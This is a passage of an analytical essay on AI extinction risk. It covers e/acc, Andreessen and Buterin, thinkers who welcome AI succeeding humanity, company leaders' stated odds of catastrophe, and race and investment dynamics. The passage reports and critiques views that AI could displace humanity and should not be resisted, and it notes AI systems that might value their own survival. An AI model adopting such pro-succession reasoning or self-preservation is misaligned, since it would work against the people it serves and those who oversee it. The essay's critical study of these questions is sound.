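The founding *Notes* move directly from physics to ethics. Verdon and bayeslord argue that the universe favors growing, ever smarter civilizations, then write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts about how things are do not by themselves establish how they ought to be, so someone could accept the physics and still prefer a smaller civilization with people in it.

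A reader made the point with a concrete example in a comment under the *Notes*. In it, a doctor could treat your mother's cancer but declines because it is the will of the universe that her body should feed younger living things. The doctor then spends the rest of the visit explaining nitrogen mineralization. Even if the science were accurate, the reader argued, you would look for another doctor.

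Verdon's main reply is that physics is a better guide than human values. He told Hsu that some critics ask why he wants to maximize suffering, and that from a physicist's standpoint suffering is "not even an objective thing". He considers pain a rough signal of threats to our survival, and thinks we would do better to pursue survival directly and measure it in energy. He compares critics who call e/acc insufficiently human-centered to people who yelled at Galileo for moving the Earth from the center of the universe. But Galileo was correcting a factual error about the planets, and caring more about one's children than about energy capture is not a factual error. Nor is energy capture good because it can be measured, since a planet's mass can also be measured and heavier planets are not better.

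He also argues that resistance is pointless. His slogan, "accelerate or die", means that groups that slow down will lose out to groups that don't, and he told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop progress. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* objects that e/acc sacrifices human dignity to a technological imperative that its supporters present as inevitable. Also, if nobody can stop acceleration, it doesn't need a movement to support it, and the movement can make a difference only if physics leaves people a choice.

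None of this is an explicit claim that human extinction would be acceptable, but Verdon and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that minds will have to move into non-biological bodies to reach the stars. Hsu asked what Verdon would say to someone attached to their "ape body", for whom nothing could make up for the loss of humanity. Verdon said he understood the feeling, since evolution favors creatures that want their own kind to continue. But he said people should step outside that evolutionary game and see that humans and machines are made of the same rare, precious, lifelike matter.

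Verdon wants people and machines to live in symbiosis and does not hope for human extinction. He expects AI to lengthen human lives and perhaps redesign human biology for Mars. He thinks the danger is small for now because today's AI systems have little or no interest in their own survival, though he allows that people could build ones that care about it. So he partly denies the risk, and his moral measure would tolerate extinction if it happened. He spoke most firmly about death when discussing a different future, in which a world government uses a single powerful AI to control everyone. He said he would "rather die than let that outcome happen", or else move to Mars with Musk. He was speaking only of his own death, whereas Compton, if Pearl Buck quoted him correctly, preferred tyranny to the end of mankind.

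### Andreessen's denial

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought these ideas to a much larger audience. In "Why AI Will Save the World", which his firm published in June 2023, he called the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation" and the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argued that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, but that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

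This is a poor argument against the danger that most safety researchers describe. A chess program isn't alive and wants nothing, but it still takes your queen if that helps it win. An AI system could likewise do great harm while pursuing a badly chosen target, without having any feelings about people. Andreessen made a stronger point when he asked what observation would prove the pessimists wrong, and how anyone would know the danger was getting close. The same questions apply to his own certainty that machines will never have goals of their own.

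Andreessen thought the developers who warn about AI and keep building it were boasting. He compared them to Oppenheimer, of whom the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said that "some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". Andreessen advised readers to watch what the developers do and ignore what they say. He wrote that other people who warn of extinction are paid to do so or belong to something like a cult.

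Andreessen did accept that criminals and hostile governments would misuse AI, and proposed countering them with existing laws and defensive uses of AI. He thought the greatest risk was that China would dominate the technology. He gave no probability of extinction and did not need one, because if p is zero, building AI passes the break-even rule whenever success would improve the world at all. His position therefore does not show how much extinction risk he would accept for the benefits.

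In October 2023, Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In it he wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". As 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* reported, he linked to two anonymous e/acc leaders, and his list of the names under which people attack technology began with "existential risk".

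A columnist for Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. Few people were, but a pause on the most capable general-purpose systems might also delay some medical discoveries, so the question does not fully rebut Andreessen's accusation. However, his accusation settles the matter only if AI carries no risk of killing people. Otherwise, one has to compare the lives lost through delay with the lives endangered by haste.

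Andreessen shares e/acc's slogans more than its philosophy. Fortune's report on the manifesto describes his hope for a world of 50 billion people, and Axios quotes him as writing that "all the machines work for us". Verdon and bayeslord would be unlikely to write that, because they dismiss loyalty to the human form as a new geocentrism. Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto, and on January 1, 2026 it reposted a 2023 podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen discuss it.

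Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded in November 2023 with an essay called "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually does harm. But he thought AI was an exception, because a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, even on Mars, while a terrible war or runaway climate change probably would leave some. He proposed a movement called d/acc, in which the "d" stands mainly for "defensive". It would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as better vaccines and more secure software, ahead of those that make attack easier. Buterin also disliked the idea of kindly machines keeping humans as pets, and hoped people could merge with AI and keep some control.

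In January 2025, Buterin went further, writing that governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if milder measures such as legal liability proved too weak. Andreessen and Verdon both reject controls on that scale, arguing that only a world government could enforce them. Verdon told Hsu that such a government would attract the people who should not run it, and that the greatest danger is one company or country getting far ahead of the rest. He proposes to prevent this by spreading AI widely, including through open-source models.

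Buterin also worries about concentrated power, which is why "decentralization" is another meaning he gives the "d" in "d/acc". But spreading AI protects people more reliably from a tyrant with a monopoly on it than from AI that nobody can control. In 2015, Slate Star Codex made much the same objection to OpenAI's plans.

### How many accelerationists accept the risk?

No survey appears to have asked accelerationists whether they deny the danger or accept it, so the evidence comes from a few public figures and from arguments online. One of those arguments followed *Winning the power to lose* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Katja Grace. She wrote that nearly everybody benefits from a great future and from staying alive, which puts most people on the same side. On that view, accelerationists and their opponents disagree mainly about the size of the risk.

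Adam Kaufman, a reader, replied that some accelerationists fully understand the danger but want different things. He wrote that some people would happily take a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of superintelligence that does what people want, while others would refuse a 10% chance of extinction for a 90% chance of utopia. By the break-even formula, a risk-neutral person takes the even bet only if success would be worth more than twice ordinary life. Another reader, Knight Lee, thought that accelerationism correlates strongly with a low p(doom) and that very few people expect humanity to die and are content with it. But Lee counted opponents of AI regulation, such as Altman, as accelerationists, and a narrower definition might give a different answer.

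Matthew Barnett, a self-described accelerationist and co-founder of Mechanize, which builds environments for training AI models, said that his disagreements with other people often come down to values as well as facts. They disagree about how bad it would be to delay medicines that could save people now alive, and how bad it would be if AI did not share human goals. Barnett thinks human extinction would be a tragedy for the present generation, and he gives that generation most of the weight. As far as he cares about the distant future, however, he doesn't "particularly favor humans over AIs".

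The commenter lumpenspace, who admires Land, gave different estimates of doom depending on how it is defined. If doom means a silent universe with no intelligence in it, lumpenspace thinks advanced AI makes it less likely. If it means that humans stop being the most intelligent species, lumpenspace called the chance "quite high" but was untroubled, reasoning that nobody now alive has many decades left anyway. These comments show that some accelerationists accept the outcome, but not what share do, and they come from a forum whose regular readers think about extinction far more than most people do. Among the movement's prominent figures, denial seems more common. Andreessen denies the risk outright, and Verdon plays it down.

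### People who expect AI to succeed us

The idea that machines could replace humanity without anything of value being lost is older than e/acc. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, opened his 1988 book *Mind Children* by predicting that our "artificial progeny" would usurp the human race. In *Robot*, published a decade later, he imagined the machines supporting people through a long and comfortable retirement, and wrote that we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Moravec did not recommend killing anyone, but he welcomed the end of biological humanity provided that it happened the way parents give way to children.

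In his 2005 book *The Artilect War*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", his word for godlike artificial intellects. He expected a war with billions of deaths between Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who want to stop them. He describes Cosmists as knowing that artilects might exterminate humanity but wanting to build them anyway, because they consider this humanity's highest purpose. De Garis found the choice agonizing but ultimately sided with the Cosmists. Of the people in this section, he comes closest to accepting a risk of extinction in the full sense, because he thought the danger was real and terrible and still thought building artilects was worth the risk.

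Larry Page's views are harder to establish, because the accounts come from other people. At a birthday party for Musk in California's Napa Valley, which writers date to either 2013 or 2015, Musk asked Page why he was so sure that digital minds wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page accused him of being a "speciesist", someone who thinks less of a life form because it is made of silicon. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, wrote in *Life 3.0* that Page thought digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds go free. Musk later told the story as proof that Page didn't care whether humanity survived. Tegmark's version also fits a simpler reading, that Page thought a disaster unlikely. Page doesn't say in either account that he would welcome extinction.

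Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a founder of reinforcement learning, the training of AI by reward, has publicly argued for accepting succession by AI. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he quoted Moravec's advice to bow out, said that AIs "could displace us from existence", and concluded that "we should not resist succession". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a talk in which he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. In *The future of AI*, the abstract for another talk, he urges people to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

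Richard Sutton set out his reasoning most fully in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*). He argued that humanity has no government or shared view that could decide how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that control will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced humans. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he told an audience in Shanghai much the same that month.

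Each step is plausible, but together they prove less than Sutton seems to think. Countries that disagree about how to run the world have still agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Even if succession is inevitable, it could be bad, as death usually is. It also might take ten years or three hundred, and the difference would matter a great deal to the people alive in the meantime.

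Sutton conceded to Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and said he was mainly asking how people should feel about it. He saw reason to feel good because the arrival of designed minds is the fourth great stage in the history of the universe, after stars, planets and life, and because people can choose to see those minds as their offspring. Patel answered that kinship doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Nazis were human, and anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would hesitate to hand them power. He suggested giving AI sound values, as parents do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone agrees on, and warned people against feeling entitled to a future that always suits them because they were here first. But he agreed that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

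The condition that succession be voluntary makes Sutton's position milder than the 2023 talk suggests. He predicts extinction as a possibility and appears willing to tolerate it, but he celebrates the arrival of better minds, which might include enhanced humans. The condition is also hard to reconcile with his argument that succession is inevitable, because a voluntary succession is one that people can refuse.

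### What the successors would have to be worth

Someone who holds the successor view assigns extinction a value of s instead of 0, which makes the acceptable risk (k − 1)/(k − s). Nobody knows what the successors would be like, so s has to be an average over the possibilities. Suppose their civilization would be worth four times as much as ordinary human life if they were conscious and had worthwhile aims, and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that success with humans still around would make the world 25% better, so that k is 1.25.

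| Chance that the successors are conscious and have worthwhile aims | Expected value of being replaced (s) | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 24% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 29% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 56% |
| 25% or more | 1 or more | no limit |

For a risk-neutral person with these values, a one-in-four chance that the successors are worthwhile makes any level of risk acceptable. If that chance is above about 31%, s is greater than k, and the person should prefer replacement to a future in which AI goes well and humans survive. The result depends heavily on the figure of four, which is invented, as any such figure would have to be. If the successors would suffer, s is below zero, and at s = −1 the acceptable risk is 11%.

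The model also leaves out how the humans disappear. Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, distinguishes the badness of going extinct from the badness of being extinct. If AI systems killed eight billion people, a flourishing machine civilization afterwards would do nothing for the victims. The comfortable retirement Moravec imagines for humanity would avoid most of that harm. Someone with a person-affecting view would refuse to offset the harm to the victims against the value of the machine civilization.

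Torres also distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which our species dies out, from "final" extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Supporters of AI successors object only to final extinction, and Torres calls them pro-extinctionists. The label fits Moravec, but it fits Sutton less well because he insists on consent. Torres's complaint about the word "humanity" is more convincing. Someone who counts digital minds as part of humanity can promise to save it from extinction while still expecting every biological human to die, and most listeners would not guess that the promise means this.

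Critics have focused on whether there would be anyone to enjoy this future. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels in which no one is conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Verdon and bayeslord answer that there is "no need to worry about creating 'zombie' forms of higher intelligence", because conscious minds would outcompete unconscious ones in evolution. They offer no evidence for this. Natural selection acts on what a creature does, so an unconscious machine that behaved as cleverly as a conscious one would compete just as well.

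Barnett avoids the problem by denying that consciousness is what matters morally. He thinks a mind deserves moral concern if it is complex, makes long-term plans and pursues goals in the world, even if its preferences look "bizarre or meaningless" to people. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, replied that even on this view some AI futures could be many times better than others, so Barnett should still care a great deal about which one happens.

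Lumpenspace, in the same discussion, argued that more intelligent beings have worthier goals, giving the example that chimpanzees do not care about the Poincaré conjecture. Knight Lee answered that intelligence is just skill at achieving a goal, whatever the goal is, and that humans love truth and beauty because of our particular evolution. quetzal_rainbow added that most traits that become fixed in a species are accidents with no effect on survival. By that reasoning, evolution could easily lead to a future controlled by something with an arbitrary obsession.

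Some supporters of succession accept that most possible successors would be a disaster. In 2025 Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media company, held a symposium in San Francisco on what he calls a "Worthy Successor". Samuel's *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'* describes this as an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly let it take control. Faggella wants it to be conscious and to keep developing new abilities and values, and he does not think today's developers are on course to build one. His standard meets the objection about empty successors in principle, but no one yet has a reliable test for whether a machine is conscious.

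Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, told fellow safety researchers in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* that some people argue the planet would be much better off if intelligent machines populated it and humans were gone. "I disagree," he said, and added that they could take a vote on it.

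## 2023 to 2025: Company leaders give odds of catastrophe and keep building

From 2023 onwards, several leaders of large AI companies said publicly that AI might kill everyone or do comparable damage. Some gave odds, and all of them kept building it. Hardly any leaders of such companies, though, have endorsed Sutton's view that people should not resist being succeeded by machines.

| Date and speaker | Occasion | Words | Outcome and deadline | What the company did next |
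|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023, Sam Altman (OpenAI) | StrictlyVC interview | "lights out for all of us" | Everyone dies; no odds, no deadline | Released GPT-4 in March 2023 |
| May 2023, Altman, Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | One-sentence public statement | "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | Extinction; no odds, no deadline | Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, Google its first Gemini models in December |
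| October 2023, Amodei | *The Logan Bartlett Show* | "somewhere between 10 and 25 percent" | Catastrophe for civilization, including through misuse and conflict; no deadline | Released Claude 3 in March 2024 |
| March 2024, Elon Musk (xAI) | Abundance Summit | "about 10% or 20% or something like that" | End of humanity; no deadline | Raised $6 billion in May 2024 |
| October 2024, Musk | Investment conference in Riyadh | "10 to 20 percent, that it goes bad" | Undefined; no deadline | Raised another $6 billion in December |
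| March 2025, Musk | Podcast with Senator Ted Cruz | "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" | Robots annihilate humanity; five to ten years | Released Grok 4 in July |
| June 2025, Sundar Pichai (Google) | *Lex Fridman Podcast* | "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" | Undefined; no deadline | Released Gemini 3 in November |
| July 2025, Musk | Launch of Grok 4 | "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" | AI turns out not to be good for humanity; no odds | Released the model without a safety report |
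| September 2025, Amodei | Axios AI+ DC Summit | 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" | Undefined; no deadline | Released Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that month |

Of these speakers, only Musk said that the good outcome outweighs the bad one. The others described a danger without saying whether they would accept it for the benefits.

### What Altman, Amodei and Pichai said

Altman's phrase comes from an interview with the journalist Connie Loizos, in which an audience member asked for his best and worst cases. According to *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he first said the best case was "so unbelievably good" that anyone describing it would sound crazy. He imagined people and AI systems discovering more in a year than humanity had in 70,000. He then gave the worst case, which he said was important to state. *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (Bove, 2023)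 reported both cases later that month.

Altman gave no odds, so nobody can work out from his remarks what risk he would accept. His description of the best case suggests a very large k, the value of success compared with ordinary life. If the only alternative were never building AI, a k that large would justify almost any risk to a risk-neutral person. But Altman did not draw that conclusion. He called for much more safety work, and said that in the short term he worried more about people accidentally misusing a powerful system than about a machine that "wakes up and decides to be evil".

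Altman also thought the safest future was one in which powerful AI arrives soon but then improves slowly, and he wanted OpenAI to release weak systems early so that people and governments could get used to them. One reader of the transcript understood why someone might think an early arrival was better, but not why it would be safer, and guessed that Altman feared China would take the lead in a longer race.

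Altman promised that OpenAI would release GPT-4 once it was confident it could do so safely, and that the company would generally move "much more slowly than people would like". GPT-4 appeared about two months later. By then, Google and Microsoft had started what Fortune (2023) called an AI arms race. OpenAI said it had spent six months making the model safer, so the date alone does not show that Altman broke his promise.

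In May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety wrote and published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signers who worked in AI, and noted that the leaders among them were building the technology they were warning about. Signing committed them to very little. Someone could honestly sign whether they put the chance of extinction at 0.1% or 50%, and the statement contained no request for companies to stop or slow down. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* went a little further, calling for global action on the scale of past cooperation over nuclear weapons.

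Amodei gave his range of 10% to 25% in October 2023 on *The Logan Bartlett Show*, a technology podcast. The range combined the risks of an AI model going wrong by itself, people or governments misusing one, and AI setting off conflict between them. It is often quoted without a date or occasion, as in Axios' column about boarding an unsafe plane. The column also misleads by describing the range as a chance that AI "wipes away our species", since much of what Amodei included could happen without human extinction.

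Amodei was no more specific in September 2025. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he said "I really hate that term" before answering 25%, and he put the chance of things going "really, really well" at 75%. In Axios' *Amodei on AI*, the reporter, not Amodei, defines p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. His two figures add up to 100%, which excludes a mixed outcome, so he probably meant them as a rough impression. The 25% doesn't show that his estimate had risen since 2023, because it was already the top of his range then.

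He expects the danger to come from later models, which Anthropic is trying to build. In November 2024 he told a conference that existing models were "not smart enough" and not autonomous enough to be much of a danger, as Fortune (2024) reported.

Pichai's remark is the hardest to interpret, because reporters shortened it. Axios quotes him as saying he was optimistic "but ... the underlying risk is actually pretty high". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, the missing words are "that doesn't mean I think". In the full sentence as printed, Pichai denies that the risk is high, which is almost the opposite of the shortened version. However, he may have abandoned the sentence halfway through, as people often do, and meant "that doesn't mean—I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". This second reading fits better with his next point, that he nevertheless has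 a lot of faith in humanity "rising up to meet that moment".

In either case, Pichai is optimistic because he thinks the risk partly corrects itself: the more dangerous AI looks, the harder humanity will work on the problem. That depends on the danger becoming visible while there is still time to act, and on somebody being able to act. In 2023, when interviewers asked him about a six-month pause, he said he saw no effective way to arrange one without governments.

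The AI researcher David Krueger rejected some critics' claim that all these warnings are advertising. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that worries about extinction are decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. He said the chief executives are "desperate" because they think they are a few years from building something that scares them. He thinks they would like someone to step in and defuse the race, but they don't generally believe that anyone can. The heads of Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia have mostly played the danger down, which suggests that talk of extinction is not an obvious way to sell AI.

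### Musk says the good outweighs the bad

Musk has given odds more often than any other head of an AI company. In March 2023 he registered xAI and, later that month, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most advanced systems. In 2026, when an interviewer reminded him of the letter, he said he was one of many signatories, according to a transcript by Cockatoo.

Musk made his plainest statement a year after the letter, during a debate at the Abundance Summit. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* quotes him as saying that there was "some chance that it will end humanity", that he probably agreed with Hinton's estimate of 10% or 20%, and that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario". In these remarks he judges the gamble favorable without mentioning rivals or saying that AI is coming anyway.

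It is less clear what Musk meant by "outweighs". He may have meant only that the good outcome is more likely, as the word "probable" suggests. But an 80% chance of success cannot justify a gamble just by being larger than the 20% chance of failure, or a 51% chance of a slight improvement would justify betting the world. If he was also weighing how good and how bad the outcomes are, he was making a judgment about expected value. By the break-even formula, a risk-neutral person would accept a 20% risk only if success made the world more than 25% better, and a 10% risk only if it made the world more than 11% better. Musk expects far more than that, so his claim is consistent on its own terms, provided he is risk-neutral and the only alternative is to do without AI.

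Musk repeated the figures for more than a year. In Riyadh in October 2024, he said that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of going bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, pointed out that he was raising billions for xAI at the time. Early in 2025, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there was "only" a 20% chance of annihilation. A 20% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 1.6 billion expected deaths, though "only" makes the figure sound reassuring.

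Two records of Musk's conversation with Ted Cruz that March differ on his answer when Cruz asked how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity. The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* quotes Musk as answering "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", over five to ten years. The transcript by The Singju Post (2025) has "Likely, maybe 10%", over ten years. The Spectator's wording is more believable, because "likely" makes little sense next to 10%, and because Musk went on to compare the situation to a glass that is "80 to 90% full".

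The comparison with a glass is misleading because a glass that is 80% full holds most of a drink, while someone with an 80% chance of extreme prosperity and a 20% chance of death will get one or the other, never four fifths of the prosperity. The two are equivalent only to a risk-neutral person. Musk used the same framing again at an event for Tesla owners later in 2025, where, according to PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk*, he said the future was "80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome" and the rest might be a "not awesome situation like Terminator".

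At the launch of Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, Musk asked whether AI far smarter than people would be good or bad for humanity, and said it would most likely be good. He added that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, since he would at least like to be alive to see it. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, and Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* report his words almost identically.

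At the Abundance Summit, Musk had made a claim about humanity's interest, which others can check by asking how likely and how good each outcome is. At the launch, he described his own curiosity. Watching superintelligence arrive may be worth a great deal to him, but his watching does not benefit the billions of people who would share the danger and might prefer that it never arrive. If he meant his curiosity as a reason to build AI, it would be a very poor one. He may just have been resigned, though. Someone who believes AI is coming whatever anyone does can take comfort in being able to watch, and Musk did not say he would trade humanity's survival for that chance.

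Hetzner connected the remark with an interview two weeks earlier in which the investor Peter Thiel struggled to say whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Musk's remark is less extreme, since he clearly treated a bad outcome for humanity as bad.

xAI's actions that week are harder to defend than anything Musk said. The day before the launch, an existing version of Grok had posted attacks on Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" on Musk's social network. The company then released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that developers customarily publish with a new model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). It published one some weeks later. Even someone who thinks a 20% risk is worth taking should want to lower it when that takes as little effort as a safety report, since each percentage point is worth 80 million lives in expectation.

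The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy told Business Insider that Musk's Abundance Summit estimate was "a bit too conservative" and gave his own as 99.999999%. A risk-neutral person who believed that figure would build AI only if success were worth more than 100 million times as much as ordinary life, so any disagreement with Musk about the size of the benefits would be irrelevant.

Yampolskiy also said he wasn't sure why Musk thought pursuing the technology was a good idea. If Musk feared that a competitor would build it first, Yampolskiy said, that made no difference, because uncontrolled superintelligence is "equally bad, no matter who makes it". Musk proposed keeping AI safe by never forcing it to lie. That might make a system easier to supervise, but an honest system can still pursue a goal that kills people.

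### What they expect to gain

Amodei wrote the most detailed account of the benefits in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works faster than people do. Even allowing for slow experiments, scarce data and slow institutions, he predicts that AI could pack 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. The possible results he lists include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, cutting cancer deaths or new cases by 95% or more, preventing Alzheimer's disease and doubling the human lifespan. He is less sure that AI will lift poor countries out of poverty or strengthen democracy, and says people would have to work for both.

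The essay is about what happens if everything goes right, so Amodei does not weigh these gains against a probability of disaster. He estimates that most of this medicine would arrive without AI, several decades later. That delay would be a huge loss for anyone who died in the meantime, but it means that AI's benefit is mostly getting the medicine sooner, and a pause of a few years would give up only a few of the years gained.

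Amodei has a personal reason to mind even a short delay. His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within the next three or four years, according to Fortune (2025). He brought this up while angrily denying that he wants to slow AI down for his own advantage. The story shows that delay can kill, but disasters can too, and Amodei concluded that people need to solve the problems urgently, not that they should ignore the chance of a catastrophe.

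"Machines of Loving Grace" also explains why Amodei usually talks about AI's dangers rather than its benefits. He writes that market forces will deliver most of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks. If he is right, Anthropic cannot justify its work by pointing to cured diseases, because those cures would arrive without it. It has to argue that its work makes a disaster less likely.

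Altman's June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, is shorter and much more confident. He writes that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is close to digital superintelligence. He expects scientific progress to accelerate enormously and intelligence to become almost too cheap to charge for. TechRadar highlighted his forecast that some kinds of work will disappear while "we'll all get better stuff". To address the danger, he proposes that researchers first solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He does not say how likely researchers are to solve alignment, or what should happen if the technology is ready before the safety research.

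Altman also says that in the most important ways the 2030s may not be wildly different, since people will still love their families and swim in lakes, though he expects enormous changes in other respects. In 2023, by contrast, he had found the best case too good to describe. His later view weakens the case for taking a large risk, because if people already have most of what matters to them, k is not much above 1 and the acceptable risk is small.

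The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for publishing his views but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine". Little in Altman's essay suggests that he had once warned of lights out for everyone.

Musk describes success mostly in economic terms. He told Cruz that in ten years AI would be smarter than the smartest human, that there would eventually be tens of billions of robots, and that goods and services would cost next to nothing. He expected that the difficulty would be finding fulfillment and meaning, which is one more reason not to equate k with wealth.

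### If others will build it anyway

These valuations would matter little if the counterfactual argument for joining the race were sound. Suppose rivals will run a 25% risk of extinction if a careful company stays out, and the risk falls to 20% if it joins. Even an extremely risk-averse person should then favor joining, because the possible outcomes are the same either way and joining makes extinction less likely.

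But if joining speeds up the race and raises the total risk from 25% to 28%, joining is wrong, again almost regardless of a person's attitude to risk. The exception is someone who thinks the company's participation would also make success more valuable, perhaps by bringing cures sooner. Success would have to be worth about 4% more for a risk-neutral person to join.

One way such totals might arise is if whoever builds superintelligence first determines how things turn out. In this invented example, the careful company has a one-in-three chance of being first if it joins.

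| What the careful company does | Risk if it is first | Risk if a rival is first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | – | 25% | 25% |
| Joins, and rivals do not change their pace | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Joins, and everyone hurries | 12% | 36% | 28% |
| Joins, but is no safer than its rivals | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In the third row, the company's project carries only a third of the risk of its competitors' projects, and its staff could truthfully say that the world would be better off if they won. The company still does harm, because it probably won't win and the likely winners are now cutting corners to stay ahead of it. If its own risk stayed at 10%, joining would do more harm than good once its rivals' risk rose above 32.5%.

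The last row is close to Yampolskiy's position. He thinks that nobody can control superintelligence, so a careful builder gains nothing by winning the race, and joining it can only leave the risk unchanged or increase it. He therefore disagrees with Anthropic about a factual question, whether a careful builder can reduce the risk.

The table also assumes that only the first system is dangerous. If every company's system could independently cause a catastrophe, adding a careful company with a 10% risk to rivals with a combined 25% risk would raise the total to 32.5%, even if no company sped up in response. To lower the total, the newcomer would have to change what its rivals do, by taking business away from them, developing safety methods they adopt or persuading governments to restrain everyone.

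Politicians make the same argument about countries. Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Senator Cruz told Musk that if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather they be American. Their argument makes sense if the danger is that a hostile government will use AI to dominate others, but not if the danger is that nobody will be able to control AI.

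### Investing in order to displace careless money

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, applied the argument to investment. In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause extinction, persuaded him that the technology was a threat. Tallinn then invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups, including DeepMind and Anthropic. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* quotes him as saying, "I want to displace money that doesn't care."

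By the spring of 2023, Tallinn thought the strategy had failed. He had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter calling for a six-month pause, and he was disappointed that Anthropic and the other AI labs he had funded would not sign it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company's policy was not to sign petitions, though Amodei personally signed the extinction statement that same spring. Tallinn still considered Anthropic far more safety-conscious than other developers, and said it could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier. But he wasn't sure that Anthropic, or anyone else, should be handling such dangerous technology.

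In a later interview with Steve Hsu on Manifold, Tallinn called experiments with the most advanced AI "completely reckless". He said he invested in AI companies to have a voice in them and to displace investors who don't care. His rule was not to accelerate the companies, and he said he kept to it by never being a major investor. That is hard to reconcile with Semafor's report that he led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million. He also seems to have had little influence. When Hsu asked whether he visited Anthropic and told Amodei to stop, Tallinn said he didn't try, because it wouldn't work.

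Tallinn has since defended the investment on other grounds. He says that Anthropic would have found venture capital without him, because well-known AI founders raise money easily, and that he spends his profits on AI safety. The first point is probably right, but it weakens the original reason for investing. His money could displace another investor's only if Anthropic turned that investor away, and AI companies have seldom turned investors away for long. The second point is stronger, though Tallinn concedes that his shares are hard to sell, so the profits might come too late if AI develops quickly. He is also unsure whether the overall effect has been good or bad. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid signaling approval of its plans and partly because owning a stake might bias his judgment of the company.

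Tallinn had mixed feelings from the start. He thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but told Semafor that "this is proliferation", since one more competitor could speed up all the others.

### Each company began by distrusting the last

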